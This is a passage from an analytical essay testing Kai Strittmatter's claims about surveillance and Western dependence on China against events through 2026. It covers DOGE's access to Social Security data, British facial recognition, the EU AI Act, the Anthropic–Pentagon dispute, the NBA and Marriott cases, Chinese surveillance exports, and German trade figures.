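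Snowden's disclosures in 2013 led Congress to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years later, and nothing comparable has happened in China. Yet the programme had run for years with the approval of a secret court. American prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia ever since. His case is good evidence that exposing abuses has consequences in a democracy, but it gives little reason to think the safeguards find abuses by themselves.

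### American data in government hands

Trump's second term has tested those safeguards harder than anything Strittmatter had seen by 2019. Annika Brockschmidt, writing in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2025), describes how Elon Musk, then advising Trump, quickly got into federal agencies with a group of young, inexperienced private employees. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted how Musk's team, known as DOGE, could access personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction on 6 June while the case continued.

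In August the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper oversight. The agency replied that the data was secure. Strittmatter's argument depends on judges, officials and the press acting as they did here, but the government kept its access anyway.

Agencies can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar information from commercial brokers without one. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to close this gap, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

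Publicity has been more effective in at least one case. In 2025 journalists revealed that the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a clearing house owned by major airlines, was selling passengers' flight records to Customs and Border Protection. That November, after members of Congress protested, the company said it would close the programme. But Congress had not changed the law, so another broker could still sell similar data.

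Courts also need lawyers who dare to bring cases. Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik's *USA* (2025) reports that the administration barred federal agencies from hiring leading law firms it considered close to the Democrats, including Perkins Coie and Paul, Weiss, and withdrew their employees' security clearances. Perkins Coie and three other firms sued, and federal judges ruled for all four in 2025. Paul, Weiss made a deal with the White House instead. The judges were as independent as Strittmatter had said, but a firm that has settled may hesitate to represent a client who wants to sue the government over surveillance.

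### Cameras in Britain, bans in Europe

British police have been expanding their use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and credited the system with 962 arrests. In August 2025 the government announced ten more camera vans for seven other forces.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and kept using the technology. Police expanded the system over the next five years, but Parliament had still passed no law specifically on it when the government opened a consultation about one in December 2025.

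The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring by companies as well as public authorities since 2 February 2025. It also bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

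The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in the West to the legal barrier Strittmatter had in mind, though it has gaps. It does not cover national security, and it treats searches of recorded footage as "high-risk" rather than banning them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the bans on social scoring and real-time identification.

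Hungary soon tested the AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital-rights groups said the law violated the Act, but no European court had stopped it by the time of the Budapest march on 28 June. A huge crowd marched anyway, and the police later said they would not prosecute participants. Parliament had written the surveillance into law, and ordinary people made that law unworkable. This fits Strittmatter's call to fight for democratic values better than his confidence in legal rules.

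### When the company refuses

In a dispute in early 2026, a company tried to limit government surveillance, the reverse of Strittmatter's picture of laws restraining greedy companies. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, allow the military to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

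The quarrel centered on the word "lawful". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The law offered little protection here, and for the moment the restraint came from the company. Strittmatter's warning against relying on companies still applies, because if one company refuses, the government can look for another supplier.

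Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The San Francisco ruling protected a company's freedom to object to surveillance but did not change the government's power to buy the data.

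## Business dependence on China and what he says it costs

Trade with China has made Western companies, universities and publishers vulnerable to pressure from the Party, although it was supposed to make China freer. A company that annoys the Party usually has to apologise or risk losing its customers in China, whereas one that defies its own government can sue, as Anthropic did. Strittmatter thinks too many Western institutions and businesses have given way.

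### Change through trade

For decades Western politicians defended doing business with China with the theory of change through trade, known in German as *Wandel durch Handel*. As Strittmatter summarised it to getAbstract in 2019, the Chinese would adapt their economic life to the West's, and then their society and politics would open up too.

Visitors could see some grounds for this. Deng Xiaoping had ended the leader cult of Mao's time and let cities and provinces experiment. Environmental, religious and civil rights groups formed outside the Party's control. Oertel (2025) writes in *Fighting Spirit*, a policy paper on Europe's competition with China, that Europeans hoped engagement would move China towards liberal democratic norms, or at least the rule of law.

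Strittmatter gives two reasons why the theory failed. The Party never gave up its claim to rule alone, and Xi Jinping reversed the earlier loosening by bringing back repression and the leader cult and again treating the West as an ideological enemy. If the Party was never going to share power, the theory was wrong from the start, but if Xi made the difference, people who traded with China in 2000 made a reasonable bet. Strittmatter leans towards the first view, since he calls the West "very naive". But his account of the groups that sprang up suggests that the theory was half right, because Chinese society did change while the same party stayed in charge.

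German business long believed that trade would change China. In *Das Narrativ der „deutschen Abhängigkeit von China“*, a Heidelberg study of the German debate, Zhu (2021) describes a split among business groups in late 2018. The industry federation BDI warned against relying too much on the Chinese market, while the chambers of commerce still expected trade to bring change. Their head of foreign trade said that one had to weigh every word with such an important partner, a sign that trade was already affecting how Germans talked about China.

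### How the pressure works

Strittmatter describes how China pressures institutions that depend on it for something they cannot easily replace, such as customers or entry visas. When an institution, or somebody who works for it, says something the Party dislikes, the authorities threaten to cut off access, and the institution apologises. Next time it keeps quiet without being asked, which saves Beijing a lot of work. This self-censorship resembles the internalised control he found among Chinese citizens.

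Shahbaz (2018) gives several examples in *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, a Freedom House report. The Chinese internet regulator blocked Marriott's website and booking app after a customer survey listed Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Macau as countries. It lifted the block once Marriott declared its support for China's territorial integrity. Mercedes-Benz apologised for quoting the Dalai Lama in an advertisement on Instagram, which China blocks, so the advertisement can hardly have been meant for Chinese customers.

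Strittmatter told getAbstract that democracies were abandoning their own model "slice by slice". The image fits because each concession is small. Managers at Marriott had to make a decision about a drop-down menu, not choose between free speech and the Chinese market, and refusing would have cost the company a great deal. Giving in harmed everyone else instead, by slightly narrowing the range of things people say in public about Tibet.

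Strittmatter said quite a few China scholars censor themselves because they want to be allowed into the country. European universities accept professorships paid for by Beijing, and large academic publishers submit to the censors' demands. He gave no figures, which would be hard to collect because scholars seldom announce that they have dropped a sensitive topic. His weakest example is the Swiss magazine Weltwoche, which gave the Chinese ambassador a column. He called the column blatant propaganda, but readers could see who had written it, and he did not say that anyone had pressured the editors.

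### The NBA in China

On 4 October 2019 Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted in support of the protesters in Hong Kong, but soon deleted the tweet. Chinese shops removed Rockets merchandise, sponsors cancelled contracts, and broadcasters dropped the team's games and, for a time, other NBA games. The NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, defended Morey's right to speak. Strittmatter was impressed, and told getAbstract that some achievements of the Enlightenment are priceless and that a few business leaders still seemed to know it.

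He left out that the NBA first responded, two days after the tweet, by calling it regrettable that Morey's views had offended fans in China. Silver took his firmer line only after American politicians of both parties had attacked that statement. LeBron James, the league's biggest star, then said Morey had been misinformed. Silver later estimated that the league had lost up to $400 million.

The state broadcaster CCTV kept the NBA off the air almost entirely until March 2022, when it resumed regular coverage. In October 2025 the Brooklyn Nets and the Phoenix Suns played two exhibition games in Macau, the league's first in China since 2019. The NBA took a heavy loss and refused to punish Morey, but it still regained its Chinese market, which suggests that companies have more room to refuse than many of them assume. However, the NBA is in an unusually strong position because it is rich and Chinese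 fans have no substitute for it, whereas a hotel chain could lose its guests to competitors.

The pressure continued in October 2021, when the Chinese streaming service Tencent dropped the Boston Celtics' games after one of their players, Enes Kanter, called Xi a brutal dictator. Nobody knows how many other players have stayed silent to protect their shoe contracts.

Strittmatter's other encouraging example is Google. In August 2018 the press revealed that the company was planning a censored search service for China that would link searches to users' phone numbers. Some 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more transparency, according to Shahbaz, and in July 2019 Google told the US Senate that it had ended the project. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010, so it gave up only the prospect of future business.

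Both Google and the NBA risked losing support they needed at home if they gave in, Google from its engineers and the NBA from American fans and politicians. Cambridge University Press had faced similar pressure in August 2017, when it blocked about 300 *China Quarterly* articles in China at the censors' request, then restored them within days after academics protested. Marriott faced no comparable protest over its customer survey.

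### Hungary, Greece and the German glasshouse

Strittmatter applies the same reasoning to states, remarking that Hungary and Greece had in effect given China a seat in Brussels. EU foreign policy requires unanimity, so China needs only one member state on its side to block a decision. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement at the United Nations criticising China's human rights record. The Chinese state shipping company Cosco had bought a majority stake in the port of Piraeus the year before. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that the investment led Greece to block the statement.

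Zhu thinks Germans are too quick to criticise their neighbours. Economics minister Peter Altmaier warned that eastern Europe must not become dependent on Chinese investment, yet he defended Germany's own trade by saying that very few countries would be left if it traded only with democracies. When German newspapers criticised Athens, the Greek embassy in Berlin replied that China was Germany's most important trading partner. Reinhard Bütikofer, a German Green politician, told Strittmatter's own newspaper in 2017 that large states like Germany pursued their bilateral ties with China too selfishly, which gave Beijing the chance to divide Europe.

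This means Strittmatter's best-known sentence on the subject names two of the smaller offenders. It does not refute him, since he included Germany among the countries where China seeks influence.

### What the customers of iFlytek paid for

Surveillance technology links business dependence on China to the Chinese security state. Strittmatter's example from inside China is iFlytek, the country's leading voice recognition company. He told Zwald in 2018 that iFlytek ran a laboratory jointly with the Ministry of Public Security and advertised this on its Chinese website, but not on the English version. At the same time, it was selling voice recognition to BMW, Volkswagen and Toyota. The China Project quotes the book as saying that iFlytek's work for the police included "keyword-spotting technology".

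Using voice control in a car does not help the police arrest anyone. The objection is that the carmakers' money helped to support iFlytek, which also served the police and had arranged its websites so that foreigners were less likely to notice. The US government put iFlytek and other firms on its trade blacklist in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. Strittmatter called American action over the camps there overdue, but worried that Trump might use such measures only as bargaining chips in a trade war.

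### Thirty-six countries out of sixty-five

China also sells surveillance abroad. Strittmatter told getAbstract that Huawei's salespeople approach a mayor in Karachi or Lagos. The mayor may want only smart sewers and traffic lights, but the company recommends adding video surveillance with face recognition at a special price. Crime falls, he said, and the mayor wins the next election. He said more than 200 cities were using Huawei's system in 2019.

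He also said, mistakenly, that Freedom House had found Chinese surveillance technology running in 36 of the 65 countries it studied. In Shahbaz's report, 36 is the number of countries whose representatives had attended Chinese training sessions and seminars on new media or information management. Chinese firms were supplying surveillance systems that used artificial intelligence and facial recognition in 18 countries. They were also supplying internet and mobile network equipment in at least 38, but most of that equipment is unrelated to surveillance.

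Strittmatter added that half a dozen of the countries had also imported Chinese legislation, and named Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The report supports him on Vietnam, which sent officials for training in April 2017 and introduced a law closely resembling China's cybersecurity law in 2018. It mentions Saudi Arabia only as a participant in a seminar for Arab media staff. The German broadcaster DW reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the whole report as baseless and unprofessional. Strittmatter's argument still holds with the correct figure of eighteen countries, which is a real export business.

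His example from western Europe was Duisburg, a steel city on the Rhine. TelecomTV's *Huawei deepens cooperation with Duisburg to transform Germany's industrial heartland* (2018), a company announcement, promised "smart" government, port logistics and education, as well as 5G and networked sensors. It did not list facial recognition.

Duisburg's agreement with Huawei expired in the autumn of 2022, and the city said it would not renew it immediately because of "the current relations between Russia and China", according to the South China Morning Post's *Germany's 'China City' Duisburg cuts ties with Huawei*. A few months later, the city's China representative told AFP that the reasons had been "technical" and that the project had produced nothing concrete, as The Local reported. Whichever explanation is right, Duisburg could end the partnership because it had not yet built anything that depended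 on Huawei. Cosco also gave up its stake in a new port terminal.

### American technology for Chinese police

Strittmatter said much less about foreign companies selling surveillance technology to China than about China selling it abroad, although sales to China were larger for many years. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, presents an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, confidential documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. It found that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese police, government and surveillance firms over 25 years. German, Japanese and Korean companies played a smaller part.

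In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, China's main policing system. Beijing used it to censor the internet and track people it considered troublesome. One aim in Huadi's blueprint was to "consolidate Communist Party rule". After the deadly riots in Xinjiang that July, IBM told Chinese officials in a pamphlet that its technology could help them stop problems before they happened. Valentin Weber, who wrote the report on data-centric authoritarianism, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero".

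The consequences extend to people who aren't dissidents, such as the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu who want to stop officials from taking their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times to complain, and men have seized them each time, often before they set off.

IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said that it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. IBM and the other companies that answered said they had obeyed the law. They may well have, because the American ban on selling police equipment to China dates from after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989 and does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products. Sales slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang, but contracts to maintain older American systems remain common.

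These findings suggest that Strittmatter's explanation understates the companies' responsibility. He describes institutions that give up their principles because Beijing threatens them, but IBM and Cisco courted the Chinese police without needing to be threatened. The investigation also complicates his picture of a Chinese invention spreading outwards, because a former police official from Xinjiang told Kang that "these concepts all came from the West".

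### How dependent Germany is

Zhu collected 657 articles published in six German newspapers and magazines between January 2017 and April 2020, and compared their claims about dependence with economic data. More than 60% of the articles contained words such as "fear", "danger" or "threat". Many contained the argument that Germany depended on China because China was its biggest trading partner.

Exports to China accounted for only about 2.8% of the value the German economy created in 2015. Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic together traded one and a half times as much with Germany as China did in 2018, yet no business leader had asked the government to go easy on Hungary to protect exports. China also depended on Germany, especially for machinery. Early in the pandemic, when Germans were short of Chinese masks, a Chinese maker of mask-fabric machines could not expand production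 quickly because it needed a part from a family firm in Heinsberg, Germany.

Volkswagen needs China more than Germany does. The company was the usual proof of German dependence because it sold about four million cars a year in China, but joint ventures with Chinese state companies built nearly all of them there, so they were not German exports, and Volkswagen reinvested much of its profit locally. This matters to Strittmatter's argument because the mechanism he describes works on individual institutions, and a handful of companies can have a lot of influence in Berlin. Volkswagen, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and BASF made a third of all European investment in China between 2018 and 2021, according to research cited by The Local.

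Zhu's study also suggests that believing it depends on China can restrain a government even when it overestimates that dependence. According to press reports she quotes, Angela Merkel feared in 2019 that a hard line on Huawei would provoke retaliation against German firms. Strittmatter said that people need only believe in China's cameras for them to be effective, and belief in dependence on the Chinese market seems to work the same way.

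Zhu's reassurance is weakest on imports, as she partly recognises. China and India together supplied only 0.8% of Germany's medicine imports by value in 2019, but cheap products can be vital. In 2016 many German pharmacies ran out of an important antibiotic after an explosion at a Chinese factory.

### From customer to supplier

Since then the balance has shifted. Destatis' *China is Germany's most important trading partner once again in 2025* (2026) reports that China was again Germany's largest trading partner in 2025, with €251.8 billion in goods traded. German imports from China rose to €170.6 billion while exports to China fell to €81.3 billion, according to DW. Compared with the totals in iwd's *Deutschlands wichtigste Handelspartner* (2026), these figures mean China bought only about 5% of Germany's exports but supplied about 12.5% of its imports.

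In the first half of 2026, German exports to China fell by another 12.4%, according to Ost-Ausschuss' *Deutscher Außenhandel 1. Halbjahr 2026* (2026), and the trade deficit grew to nearly €53 billion from about €40 billion a year earlier. China had dropped from Germany's second-largest export market in 2021 to its ninth, according to Ammon News' *German trade deficit with China grows* (2026), a Reuters story.

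Germany has become less dependent on Chinese customers, mostly because Chinese firms are buying less from Europe. China now has less leverage from threatening to stop buying German goods than it did when Strittmatter wrote, but more from threatening to stop selling its own goods to Germany.

In April 2025, Beijing responded to Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths and of the permanent magnets made from them, which are used in electric motors. Within weeks, some European car suppliers had to halt production lines. Oertel calls the controls a "nuclear weapon" and notes that Europe's dependence on imports has grown over the past six years despite talk of reducing it. The episode is strong evidence of Chinese leverage but weaker evidence for Strittmatter's claim about self-censorship, because Beijing was fighting over trade and did not ask anyone to stop mentioning Tibet.

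Oertel agrees with Zhu that Europeans underrate themselves. The EU's economy was still slightly larger than China's in 2025, and Chinese factories that were losing American customers needed European ones. She thinks Beijing worries little about retaliation because it doubts that Europeans have the collective will to retaliate. Like Strittmatter in 2021, she warns against fatalism.

### What policy has taken up

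Strittmatter favours continued trade with China, as long as Europe is aware of the risks. His position is close to what European governments now call de-risking, reducing dependence on China in critical goods and technologies without ending trade. The EU labelled China a "systemic rival" as well as a partner in 2019, and Germany adopted de-risking in its first China strategy in 2023. Hardly any European government still defends "change through trade" in its old form.

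His warning about Huawei has also had an effect. In 2024 network operators in Germany agreed with the government to remove components made by Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The EU tightened its rules on exporting surveillance technology in 2021. It still has far to go in reducing its dependence on other countries for raw materials. Its target for 2030 is to get no more than 65% of any strategic material from a single outside country.

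The tone hardened further in October 2026, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron publicly considered shutting unwelcome trading partners out of the European market if necessary, according to Wessling (2026) in *Deutscher Handel mit China wird immer einseitiger*. China was at the centre of that discussion because of Germany's record trade deficit with the country. Merz and Macron were mainly concerned about European industry, whereas Strittmatter was concerned about what Europeans dare to say.

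Governments have done much less on that subject. Since December 2023 the EU has had an anti-coercion law that lets it retaliate when another country uses trade to force a policy on the Union or one of its members. The law does not cover cases where Chinese censors tell a publisher to withdraw articles, or where a scholar avoids writing about Xinjiang for fear of losing a visa.
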